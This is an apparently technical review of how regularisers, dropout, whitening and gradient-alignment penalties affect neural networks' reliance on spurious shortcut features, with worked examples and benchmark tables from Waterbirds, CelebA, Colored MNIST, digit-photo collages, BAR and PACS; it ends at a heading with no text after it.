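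Nagarajan and colleagues count slow convergence of this kind as one of two causes of failure on easy tasks. The other is geometric and affects the max-margin classifier itself. In one experiment, they turned handwritten digits into a large set of random features and added a single shortcut input. They raised the shortcut's agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%, and reversed the relationship at test. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the training agreement rose, although the digits alone separated the classes perfectly. The linear problem of Puli and colleagues has the same difficulty, since its noise inputs let the model memorise the exceptions to the shortcut.

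An L2 penalty also does harm at lower strengths with cross-entropy. At strength 1 the two-input solution is a = 0.13 and b = 1.27, and the model misclassifies the exceptions at any strength above about 0.04, compared with 0.47 for squared error. This is partly because cross-entropy is the flatter loss, so the same λ has more effect. Spectral decoupling at strength 1 gives a = 0.22 and b = 0. The unpenalised model can therefore fail with cross-entropy, though it did not with squared error, so spectral decoupling has a failure to correct.

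### When the two inputs always agree

Now suppose the shortcut matches the label on every training example, so x = (y, 5y) and the features are fully redundant. Every training margin is then a + b. We fix this margin at 1 and find the split between a and b that minimises each penalty.

Minimising the L2 penalty, a² + b²/25, gives b = 25a, so the shortcut supplies 25/26 of the score. Under L1, a unit of margin adds 1 to the penalty if it comes from the core feature and 0.2 if it comes from the shortcut, so the shortcut supplies the whole score. The dropout penalty, a² + b², is smallest when the two features contribute equally. The spectral decoupling penalty, (a + b)², equals 1 however the score is split between them.

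With spectral decoupling, the split between the two features therefore depends on the initial weights. If they are zero, gradient descent keeps the weights proportional to the inputs, as with the tenfold shortcut earlier, so w₂ stays at five times w₁ and the shortcut contributes 25 times as much to the output as the core feature.

| Method | Core | Shortcut | Margin if the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
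| L2 | 4% | 96% | −0.92 |
| L1 | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Dropout | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Spectral decoupling, from zero weights | 4% | 96% | −0.92 |

With a little weight decay added, as Puli and colleagues do, spectral decoupling reaches the same 96% from any starting point, because weight decay selects the shortest of the equally good weight vectors.

Dropout is the only method here that makes the model rely less on the larger input. If the shortcut's scale were 0.2, it would contribute 4% of the output under L2 and nothing under L1, and both models would still classify correctly after the shortcut was reversed. But there is a reason to choose L1 or L2 over dropout only if the shortcut is known to be the smaller input.

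### Spectral decoupling as whitening

Whitening is a way of preparing data so that every input has mean zero and variance one and no two inputs correlate. Standardisation does only part of this, since it gives every input mean zero and variance one but leaves the correlations in place. In the example with 90% agreement, one way to whiten is to keep the first input, y, and to replace the second with the part of it that y does not predict:

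(5s − 4y)/3.

This new input equals y/3 when the shortcut agrees with the label and −3y when it disagrees. Its average product with the label is 0.9/3 − 0.1·3 = 0, so it has no linear relation to the label, and an L2-penalised squared-error fit gives it no weight. Starting from the shortcut and keeping the part of y that s does not predict would give the same fit, because two whitened versions of the same data differ only by a rotation, which leaves the L2 penalty unchanged.

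*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that spectral decoupling has the same effect as whitening, but through the loss. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the output features of a trained network. With a target logit of zero, spectral decoupling penalises the classifier's mean squared score. If the inputs have mean zero, this equals the variance of the score, wᵀΣw, up to a factor of (n − 1)/n for n examples, where w is the classifier's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Let v be the same classifier's weights on the whitened inputs. Whitening makes the covariance matrix the identity, so wᵀΣw = ‖v‖². Both forms of the classifier give the same scores and therefore the same cross-entropy, so spectral decoupling with a target logit of zero is L2-penalised logistic regression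 on whitened data.

For unwhitened data, the same change of variables turns an ordinary L2 penalty into v² divided by the variance along each principal axis, a direction in which the data vary independently of the other axes. In the two-input example, the variances are 25.6 and 0.35, and the first axis is almost the same as the shortcut. The penalty on an equal contribution, in whitened units, is 73 times as large along the second axis.

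The equivalence also explains exactly what happens when the two inputs always agree. All the variance then lies along the direction (1, 5). Whitening can only rescale that direction, so the shortcut's share stays at 96%.

### The synthetic comparison

Holstege and colleagues tried no preprocessing, standardisation and whitening on data much like the two-input example. The core feature was the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. To make the shortcut, they took a sign that agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% at test, added similar noise, and multiplied the result by five. They also added q pure-noise inputs whose squares sum to 400 on average, and trained on 1,000 examples.

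Without preprocessing, test accuracy got worse as q grew, since more noise inputs make it easier to memorise the exceptions. With whitening, overall and worst-group accuracy were nearly perfect while q was below the number of examples, and still much better than without preprocessing when q was above it. Standardisation removes the shortcut's factor of five, but it also gives every noise input a variance of one. This makes the noise as a whole larger once q exceeds 400, so memorising gets easier.

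When there are more noise inputs than examples, they prove that the weights of the whitened max-margin classifier approach fixed limits as both numbers grow. With the values above, their formulas give contributions of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the shortcut. The results are still some distance from these limits at 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise inputs, where the same derivation, without taking the limit, gives about 0.64 and 0.28. The noise inputs act on the other two weights like an L2 penalty of strength 0.2, which restores part of the shortcut's contribution.

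Whitening fails when there are about as many inputs as examples. Some directions in the training data then have almost no variance, by chance. Dividing by their standard deviations inflates them enough for the classifier to use them to fit the labels. The limiting formulas imply that when there are 20% more noise inputs than examples, the noise adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.22 to each new example's score. With only 1% more, the standard deviation is about 1, as large as the score from the core feature.

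Spectral decoupling in a linear model has the same weakness, because it corresponds to whitening with the covariance of the training data. Increasing λ doesn't help when there are more inputs than examples, because the model can then give all examples the same margin, and a larger λ only lowers that margin. Holstege and colleagues whiten with an adjusted estimate of the covariance matrix, which corrects the variance along each axis so that whitening doesn't amplify the axes with the smallest variance too much. Adding weight decay to spectral decoupling has a similar effect, since it adds a constant to each diagonal entry of M, but it also restores some of the advantage of large-scale inputs.

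### Whitening on real benchmarks

For the image benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with plain training, froze it, and fitted the probe to its final features. They chose the L2 strength by validation accuracy, weighting the classes equally and using no shortcut labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with whitening was 13.5 points higher than with no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut, whitening also did significantly better than both alternatives. On MultiNLI, with features from the language model BERT, the three methods did not differ significantly.

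On Waterbirds, standardisation was thus about 10 points worse than doing nothing. By the correspondence Wager and colleagues describe, dropout on the frozen features would have roughly the same effect, though the match is only approximate with cross-entropy. The two-input example gives the opposite ranking, with dropout ahead of L2. The background may be spread over more of the ResNet's 2,048 output features than the bird is, which could explain the difference. Standardising does not correct for this duplication, and dropout favours signals that many inputs share.

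On MultiNLI, whitening moved the classifier towards directions of lower variance, as it did on the image data, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words, the shortcut in that dataset, may not be a high-variance feature, and that the model may need them to recognise some relations between sentences. They acknowledge that whitening relies on the assumption that the high-variance features are the spurious ones.

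They also added whitening to three existing methods that refit the last layer. On Waterbirds, whitening improved the two methods that reweight or rebalance the validation data, compared with both standardisation and no preprocessing. Most of the other differences were not significant. Where whitening helped little, the existing method had usually already moved the classifier away from the high-variance directions.

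### What fixed inputs leave out

In these calculations, the core feature and the shortcut each occupy one input, both are linear, and training can only change their weights. A network must also learn its features, and some, such as the shape of a bird, are not weighted sums of pixels. If plain training has produced a good detector for water and a poor one for bills, reweighting the last layer cannot improve the bill detector. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty earlier, while the network is learning its features without labels. The penalty encourages the features to have equal variance in all directions, and the paper reports consistent gains in robustness with two standard training methods, SimCLR and SimSiam.

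The linear model does not use the shortcut when trained with unpenalised squared error, but this result does not carry over to networks either. Bombari and Mondelli trained networks with one hidden layer on a two-digit version of Colored MNIST and on the boats and trucks, and found substantial reliance on the shortcut even with almost no weight decay. They explain this using a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. When this network has many more hidden units than training examples, its predictions approach those of a linear model with an L2 penalty, even if the network is trained without an explicit penalty. The strength of the L2 penalty depends on how nonlinear the hidden units are. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for tanh units, and the model relied on the shortcut. For nearly linear units it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared.

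A wide network can therefore behave as if it had an L2 penalty even with weight decay set to zero. But this result holds when the network's predictions are effectively linear in the input, so it does not apply to a network that learns to detect shapes, or to one that uses the shortcut when it is present and other inputs when dropout has deleted it.

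## All methods on the same data: collages, activity photographs and PACS

Most experiments so far covered one or two methods, each on different data, so their results are hard to compare. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney and colleagues tested spectral decoupling, both gradient penalties and input dropout on the same collages, in which four features are fully redundant. They also tested most of these methods on photographs of human activities and on PACS, which contains pictures in four visual styles. The penalties had no visible effect on the collages but brought small gains on the photographs.

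### The collages

Each collage is a small greyscale image with four square tiles from four datasets. Every tile shows one of two classes.

| Tile | Negative class | Positive class | Attainable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | 1 | 99.7% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0 | 1 | 89.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | pullover | coat | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | car | truck | 68.7% |

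All four tiles agree with the label in each of the 51,200 training collages. A positive collage, for example, contains a handwritten one, a one from a house number, a coat and a truck. In each of the four test sets of 10,240 collages, a different tile agrees with the label and the other three show either class at random. A network that relies only on the handwritten digit therefore scores close to 100% on the MNIST set and 50% on the others.

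To find the attainable accuracies, Teney and colleagues trained the same network on collages where only one tile was predictive. The network has only two hidden layers of 16 units, and the collages are shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, which leaves 64 pixels per tile. This is probably why it reaches only 68.7% on cars and trucks, whereas GoogLeNet reached 95.4% in the experiments of Shah and colleagues.

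For each method, they trained 32 networks from different random weights and reported the highest accuracy that any of them reached on each test set. A method could therefore score well on the test set for a tile other than the digit if just one of its networks had learned to use that tile.

### Chance accuracy for the penalties, slightly more for dropout

| Method (accuracy in %) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
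|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.4 |
| L2 gradient penalty | 98.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 98.9 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
| Input dropout, p = 0.5 | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| Attainable | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

The three penalties have identical scores on the last three test sets, evidently because the penalised networks all followed the digit. Networks that read the digit correctly give the same answer on nearly every collage, so on a fixed test set they get the same collages right and wrong. Networks trained on collages where only the digit was predictive scored almost the same as the penalised networks, at 49.7%, 50.5% and 49.9%.

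Dropout scored above chance outside the MNIST set, although Teney and colleagues write that none of the baselines did. If a network guesses on 10,240 collages, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 · 0.5 / 10,240), or about 0.5 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent guessers would score about 51%. The dropout scores are six to ten standard errors above 50%, too far to be luck. The effect is still small. A network would score 54.8% if it followed the house number on about 12% of the collages and the digit on the rest.

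In the linear model, dropout was also the only method that moved redundant features towards equal use, but there it made their use fully equal. On the collages, many pixels probably reveal the digit. If any one of ten is enough, dropout at p = 0.5 hides all ten on only one training step in 1,000. At p = 0.9 it hides all ten on about a third of the steps, but leaves only about six of the 64 pixels in each of the other tiles, too few to tell a coat from a pullover reliably. Teney and colleagues had hoped that very high rates would force the network to learn the other tiles, but report that this did not work.

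### What a score of 50% can hide

A network can score 50% on a tile's test set even if that tile contributes to its logit. Suppose the logit is a sum of four contributions, one per tile, with size 4 for the MNIST digit and size 1 for each of the others. The digit outweighs the other three combined, so it determines every prediction and the network scores 50% on the other test sets, although the other tiles supply three sevenths of the logit in training. The penalties may therefore have shifted some weight to other tiles without changing accuracy. With four equal contributions, a network that classified every tile perfectly would score about 69% on each test set, including MNIST. The penalties clearly did not balance the tiles, because no score outside MNIST comes near 69%.

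A different test can detect partial use. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) paired each of the ten MNIST digits with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their network combines the features from two separate ResNet-18s, one for the digit and one for the photograph, in a linear layer. At test time they replaced the digit's features with the average over all digits, so the digit no longer pointed to the wrong class.

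After plain training, the network classified 51.9% of the photographs correctly in this test, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained with digits unrelated to the label reached 88.5%. The first network had learned a good deal about the photographs, but less than it could have. The separate ResNets may have helped, since the digit and the photograph did not have to share hidden units.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also used ten-class collages of a digit and a photograph, but with one fully connected network and a digit drawn at random at test time. With ordinary ReLU units, the network classified the photographs no better than chance (10%). The difference from 51.9% shows how much the result depends on the network and on whether the test removes the shortcut or reverses it.

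Neither of these experiments included the four methods, but the second is relevant to what they can achieve. Teney and colleagues did not change the loss. They changed the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output, and represented it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the points to improve accuracy on validation collages where only the chosen tile predicted the label.

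New networks with a function tuned for the photographs relied more on the photographs and scored above chance on them, but after enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. The preference for the digit therefore depends partly on the network's design, which the penalties and dropout do not change. The tuning used validation collages for which the wanted tile was already known, so it is not a remedy for an unknown shortcut.

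### The collages again, with smoother images

A year after the first comparison, Teney and colleagues repeated it in *Predicting is not Understanding* with eight networks per method. They shrank the collages by blending neighbouring pixels instead of picking single ones. They also evened out local contrast and added faint noise to dark areas. Each network had one hidden layer of eight units.

| Method (accuracy in %) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average of all four tiles |
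|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 99.9 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 62.5 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 98.5 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 62.1 |
| L2 gradient penalty | 96.6 | 52.1 | 54.3 | 63.8 |
| Input dropout, p = 0.9 | 97.4 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 64.1 |
| Attainable | 99.9 | 92.4 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

Dropout again scored slightly above chance, with its best result, 56.1%, on Fashion-MNIST. Spectral decoupling and L1 again had no visible effect. The L2 penalty now had a small effect, which on CIFAR-10 is more than eight standard errors if the new test sets are as large as the old ones.

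The change in contrast could explain the L2 result. The original way of shrinking the images kept the strong contrast of white digits on black, which an L2 gradient penalty favours, and evening out the contrast reduces that advantage. This is a guess, because the network and the number of training steps also changed, and nobody varied the contrast alone.

The best dropout rate moved from 0.5 to 0.9. Blending makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so more of them reveal the digit and dropout must delete more to hide it. But the best rate may not mean much, because the two averages, 65.3% and 64.1%, are both so close to that of plain training. The change is a reason not to assume that either rate will suit other data.

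Teney and colleagues also trained networks on features from a frozen ResNet-18 instead of raw pixels. This raised the attainable accuracy considerably, to 98.0% for house numbers, 92.3% for clothing and 89.9% for vehicles. Plain training still scored only 49.9%, 50.7% and 49.9% on these tiles, so better features did not stop it from relying on the digit alone. The published results for ResNet features do not include spectral decoupling, the L1 and L2 penalties or dropout.

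### Penalising agreement between networks

The method that succeeded on the collages also uses input gradients, but it penalises their alignment across several networks rather than their size. Teney and colleagues train a collection of networks together and add to their ordinary losses

λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇fᵢ(xₖ) · ∇fⱼ(xₖ),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are two networks in the collection and xₖ is a training image. The product of two gradients is large when both networks respond to the same pixels in the same way, and zero when they respond to different pixels.

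Suppose two linear classifiers have logits a₁c + b₁s and a₂c + b₂s, where c and s are redundant features, and each classifier has a margin of 1 and no negative weights. The penalty for the pair is proportional to a₁a₂ + b₁b₂, which equals 1 if both use only s, 0.5 if both divide their weight evenly, and 0 if one uses only c and the other only s. The cross-entropy is the same in all three cases, so the total loss is lowest when each classifier uses a different feature. The penalty does not favour either feature.

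| Networks trained together (accuracy in %) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 32 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| 96 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |

With 32 networks each, this method averaged 76.9% and dropout averaged 65.3%. The networks specialised, and none used all four tiles. In collections of 32, the networks that did best on house numbers scored 79.3% on that test set and about 51% on the digits and vehicles.

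An L1, L2 or logit penalty builds one fixed preference into a network. The alignment penalty produces a range of networks, and someone must choose among them using information from outside the training set, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting or an expert's view of which pixels matter. The accuracies in the table assume that the best network is always chosen. A network picked at random would be less useful, because more of the networks relied on digits and clothing than on house numbers and vehicles.

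Training the networks together was important. Teney and colleagues first trained them one after another, requiring each to differ from those before it, but each new network relied on another pixel of the same digit and never used the other tiles. Ross and others had already used a similar penalty, based on the angle between gradients, and reported privately that training in sequence failed in most cases.

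The alignment penalty can still produce networks that differ only trivially. In the second comparison, eight networks averaged only 64.2%, and it took 128 networks to reach 79.2%. Gradient maps showed that this was because each network depended on one or a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues replaced the product of gradients with the squared cosine of the angle between them, and added a second penalty that measures how far a gradient lies from the directions in which real images vary. They estimated these directions from unlabelled images. A network that responds to a single pixel incurs a large penalty, because real images seldom differ in one pixel alone.

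With both penalties, eight networks averaged 76.2%. Training each network further on the pixels it used most raised this to 84.8%, close to the attainable 85.5%. But the unlabelled images included the test collages, in which the tiles vary independently. The other methods were trained without this evidence that a digit and a coat are separate things.

They also applied the approach to Camelyon17, where the task is to classify tissue images as tumour or normal, and the training and test images come from different hospitals. They trained 12 linear classifiers on features from a frozen network. On the test hospitals, the best plain classifier reached 68.4%, the best with the squared-cosine penalty 74.6%, and the best with the full procedure 82.5%. Across ten frozen networks, the full procedure improved accuracy by 0.9 to 15.1 points. These figures again depend on using test labels to choose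 the best classifier. They show that the frozen features contained useful information that plain training did not use, but not how to find the right classifier without those labels.

### Activity photographs

Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) is a dataset of photographs of six activities. In the training set, each activity takes place in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock. The test set shows the same activities in other settings, such as climbing on ice. The person's appearance is the core feature and the place is the shortcut.

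Teney and colleagues passed the photographs through a frozen ResNet-50 and trained a small network on its 2,048 output features, so gradients here are taken with respect to features, not pixels. For each method, they trained 64 networks and repeated this five times. They chose each method's strength by test accuracy.

| Method (accuracy in %) | Average network | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.0 | 64.9 |
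| L2 gradient penalty | 63.7 | 67.0 |
| L2 penalty on feature × gradient | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| L1 penalty on feature × gradient | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 64.3 | 67.0 |
| Gradient alignment, 64 networks | 64.4 | 67.1 |

Spectral decoupling gained 2.3 points over plain training, and its average varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It did about as well as the alignment penalty. But other factors had larger effects. The best of 64 plainly trained networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, was 2.9 points better than the average one. An earlier paper had reported 51.9% for plain training on BAR, with a linear classifier on ResNet features. Careful tuning and a slightly larger classifier thus added about 10 points without any penalty.

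Teney and colleagues did not run dropout on BAR. The closest substitute, the L2 penalty on feature × gradient, gave the smallest gain, 0.8 points.

Duplicated features could explain this order. On a version of Colored MNIST, Addepalli and colleagues found that 26 of a network's 32 final features closely followed the colour and 4 followed the shape, although colour was the less reliable cue. They call this duplication feature replication, and prove that a max-margin classifier relies more on a cue that appears in more copies. If all 30 features were equally strong and always agreed with the label, the classifier would give them equal weights, and colour would supply 26/30, or 87%, of the score.

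On BAR, the ResNet may use more features to represent places than to represent people, as may also be the case on Waterbirds. That would help explain why the L2 gradient penalty and the substitute for dropout, which both favour duplicated cues, did worse than spectral decoupling. However, spectral decoupling beat the L2 gradient penalty by only 0.6 points, and nobody has counted these features for BAR.

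### PACS and the transfer to VLCS

PACS contains pictures of seven classes of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Teney and colleagues used art paintings for testing and the other three styles for training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the training styles, froze it and compared the penalties on small networks trained on its features.

PACS has no designated shortcut. A cue such as fur texture may help in photographs and fail in paintings, but nobody has controlled or measured how often it matches the label. The results therefore show how well a penalty works when the image style changes, which may or may not involve a shortcut.

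Teney and colleagues tested the best networks on VLCS, another image collection, without further training, to check that the networks' success on the PACS test pictures was not luck. The task was to detect horses and people, scored by AUC averaged over the two classes.

| Method | PACS, average network (%) | PACS, best of 64 (%) | VLCS, best PACS network (AUC × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.5 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
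| L2 gradient penalty | 85.1 | 85.8 | 74.1 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 84.7 | 86.1 | 76.3 |
| L2 penalty on feature × gradient | 84.6 | 85.5 | 73.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 84.5 | 85.2 | 74.6 |
| Gradient alignment, 64 networks | 85.1 | 86.8 | 79.7 |

Spectral decoupling, the best of the size penalties on BAR, made no difference here. The L2 gradient penalty improved the average network on PACS by 0.6 points, about twice the variation between runs, but on VLCS its best network did slightly worse than plain training's. The L1 penalty barely changed the result on PACS and gained 1.7 points on VLCS. No measure of spread is given for VLCS, so differences this small may be noise. The alignment penalty's gain of 5.1 points is clearer. Adding spectral decoupling to it cancelled that gain, giving an AUC of 74.5.

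Dropout was absent from this comparison too. Teney and colleagues had done much of their development on the art paintings, because published results suggested that improvements would be clearest there. They reported results for the size penalties on art only, but they tested the alignment penalty on the other styles as well. Across all four styles, its average network scored 0.9 points higher than plain training.

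### Why the photographs show gains and the collages do not

The tests partly explain this. In three of the four collage test sets, the digit matches the wrong class half the time, so another tile affects the prediction only if it can outweigh the digit. The BAR test photographs show each activity in a different place from the training photographs. Climbers, for example, appear on ice instead of rock, and ice doesn't necessarily suggest one of the other five activities. A network that relies mostly on the place and a little on the person can therefore still be right, and relying slightly more on the person can raise its accuracy. On those three collage test sets, an equally slight shift from the digit to another tile would leave accuracy at 50%.

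The frozen features also affect the results. A ResNet trained on a large collection of photographs already has features that detect people, so a penalty on BAR only has to change how much the classifier uses them. On the collages, the network must learn to tell coats from pullovers while the digit already keeps the loss close to zero.

Addepalli and colleagues separated these two problems in their two-ResNet network. After plain training, accuracy from the photograph alone was 51.9%. It rose to 65.1% when they kept the learned features and retrained only the last layer on data where the digit was random. Training the whole network on such data gave 88.5%. A penalty on the last layer could therefore recover at most about 13 points, and most of the remaining 23 depend on learning better features.

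Their own penalty requires the network's features to be reconstructable from its output scores, which discourages the network from discarding a cue. Applied to the last layer alone, the penalty raised accuracy from the photograph to 59.1%. Accuracy reached 68.1% after they also adjusted the two ResNets with the last layer fixed. A penalty can thus change how a network uses fully redundant features, at least when the network has already learned something about both and the test removes the shortcut instead of reversing it.

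Good features are only part of the explanation, since plain training on frozen ResNet features still scored at chance on the collages. The datasets also differ in how completely the easiest cue solves the training task. In the collages, the digit alone gives 99.7% accuracy. In BAR, the place is a less exact cue, because some photographs of climbers show little rock and some backgrounds would suit several activities. The loss on such photographs stays large until the network also uses the person. Plain training on BAR therefore probably learns both cues to some extent, so a penalty can change how much the network relies on each.

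The gains may also have little to do with the shortcut. A small network trained on 2,048 features can overfit, and every penalty in the BAR comparison limits overfitting. All of them raised accuracy, by 0.8 to 2.3 points, although they favour different features. If they mainly reduced overfitting, accuracy should rise about as much on new photographs of climbers on rock as on those of climbers on ice, whereas less reliance on the place should raise it mostly on ice. The BAR results cover only unusual places, such as ice, so they fit both explanations.

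## Spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, CelebA and medical images

Spectral decoupling gained at most 2.3 points in the comparison on photographs, but *Gradient Starvation* had earlier reported gains of more than 40 points on both Colored MNIST and CelebA. The Colored MNIST result is more surprising because the shortcut in that dataset is dominant. Much of the difference between the earlier gains and those on photographs comes from how the researchers chose the settings and how carefully they tuned plain training.

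### Colored MNIST

Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data and 10% of the test data. The digit agrees with the label in 75% of both sets. *Gradient Starvation* reports the following accuracies for small networks, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.5% | 67.1% |
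| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Plain training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM (Arjovsky and colleagues) and REx both compare the two halves of the training data. Spectral decoupling did about as well when the halves were pooled.

If a network recognises every digit correctly but follows the colour on a fraction r of the images where digit and colour conflict, its training accuracy is 75% + 10%·r and its test accuracy is 75% − 65%·r. The test accuracy corresponds to r = 0.79 for plain training and r = 0.10 for spectral decoupling.

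The researchers then tested what the trained networks had learned using four versions of the images: coloured digits, grey digits, colour without a digit, and blank grey images. On colour alone, plain training and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour, which usually indicates the wrong label at test time. IRM scored 49.6%, about what a network that ignores colour would get. On coloured digits, plain training scored 23.9% and spectral decoupling 67.2%.

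On colour alone, the network's predictions were less certain with spectral decoupling (entropy 0.41) than after plain training (entropy 0.00). If the paper uses natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, close to colour's 85% reliability in training. According to *Gradient Starvation*, a network trained with spectral decoupling learns both the colour and the digit, and the digit determines its predictions at test because the network is less confident in the colour.

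### Why the penalty alone does not explain the result

For the digit to prevail, it must have a larger effect on the logit than the colour. Minimising the penalised loss does not lead to this. Let d be +1 or −1 according to the digit and c according to the colour, and write the logit as a·d + b·c. Digit and colour conflict on 32.5% of the training images, and the label then matches the colour 65.4% of the time. On these images the logit has size v = b − a in the direction of the colour. With the penalty (λ/2)f², the loss on them is lowest when

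1/(1 + e^(−v)) + λv = 0.654.

At v = 0 the left side is only 0.5, so the solution is positive for every λ. The penalty brings the logit closer to zero but never changes its sign, so the classifier follows the colour at every penalty strength.

| λ | Digit (a) | Colour (b) | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.1 |

The penalty even increases the relative weight of colour. A nonlinear model of the same two inputs would do no better, because a and b already allow the best logit for every combination of digit and colour. Switching the penalty on late does not help either. If the two inputs have the same scale and the weights start at zero, gradient descent in small steps raises v from zero and never makes it negative, whatever the schedule for λ.

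A large network can also memorise individual images. It could then give every training image the same margin, as Puli and colleagues' account of spectral decoupling would predict, and its training accuracy would be 100%. If it used only the digit and the colour, its training accuracy would be 85% at the minimum of the loss. The reported 70.0% is far below both figures, so the network had not come close to minimising its loss in either way.

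The appendix of *Gradient Starvation* gives some of the missing details. The penalty began only after 450 of the 2,000 training steps, with a strength of 0.00002. In the formula as printed, this is almost no penalty, because a fitted example can still reach a margin of 8.7, or a probability of 99.98%. It seems too weak to explain the drop in training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%. The code may scale the penalty differently, for instance by summing it over images while averaging the cross-entropy.

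The researchers chose these settings, and those for the other methods, by accuracy on the test data, in which colour is reversed. They describe the experiment only as a probe, which indicates that spectral decoupling offers some control over what a network learns. Networks trained with different strengths and starting times will rely on colour to different degrees, and choosing by test accuracy selects those that rely on it least. This choice therefore supplies the one fact missing from the pooled training data, which is that colour is the wrong feature.

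Ordinary overfitting also began at roughly step 450, and the paper suggests one might therefore find the starting time without test data. Among other things, the two-input model omits memorisation, which may have contributed to the digit's success. But the 68.4% comes from settings chosen on the test data, and it is not evidence that spectral decoupling can overcome a dominant shortcut by itself.

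### CelebA and class imbalance

In CelebA, gender is an imperfect shortcut for hair colour. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images (1,387 of about 162,000). *Gradient Starvation* reports these results for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Learning from Failure | not given | 81.24% |
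| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

Learning from Failure trains a second network to rely on the shortcut and gives more weight to the images this network does poorly on. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the worst group and needs shortcut labels for every training image. Spectral decoupling closed most of the gap to group DRO without these labels.

These results come from the variant with a separate λ and target logit γ for each class. Dark hair was 5.65 times as common as blond hair in the data, so some of the gain may come from correcting this imbalance rather than from reducing the network's reliance on gender.

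Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, point out that CelebA has about 50 times as many non-blond men as blond men. Together with the other counts, this implies that only about a quarter of the women are blond, so "dark" is the better guess for both men and women when the hair is unclear. In log-odds, class imbalance puts "blond" at a disadvantage of log 5.65 = 1.7, and for men the total disadvantage is log 50 = 3.9. Balancing the classes would therefore remove a little under half of the disadvantage for blond men, even if the network still used gender as before.

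The chosen settings have a similar effect. The best values were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for dark hair, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond. With a single logit that is positive for blond, the loss on a dark-haired image, log(1 + e^f) + (λ/2)(f − γ)², is lowest at a logit of −1.55, and the corresponding loss on a blond image is lowest at +4.0. The midpoint between the two is about 1.2, whereas a symmetric penalty would put it at zero. A face whose logit is halfway between the two minima is therefore classified as blond.

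Such a shift should raise accuracy on blond faces and lower it on the much more common dark-haired ones, and average accuracy did fall by 3 points. Shrestha and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA. In a single run of each method, spectral decoupling raised accuracy, averaged equally over the four combinations of hair colour and gender, from 80.3% to 88.6%, about the same as group DRO at 88.5%. Across the methods they tested, gains on blond faces came with losses on the others, and they concluded that the methods shift predictions towards one hair colour or the other instead of learning the task better.

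The obvious comparison would be plain training on equal numbers of blond and dark-haired images. Puli and colleagues argue that removing surplus examples changes the max-margin classifier that plain training converges to, while giving the rare class more weight in the loss does not, but that the smaller dataset leads to more overfitting. For future work, they suggest comparing plain training with spectral decoupling on such reduced data.

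### Comparisons with tuned plain training

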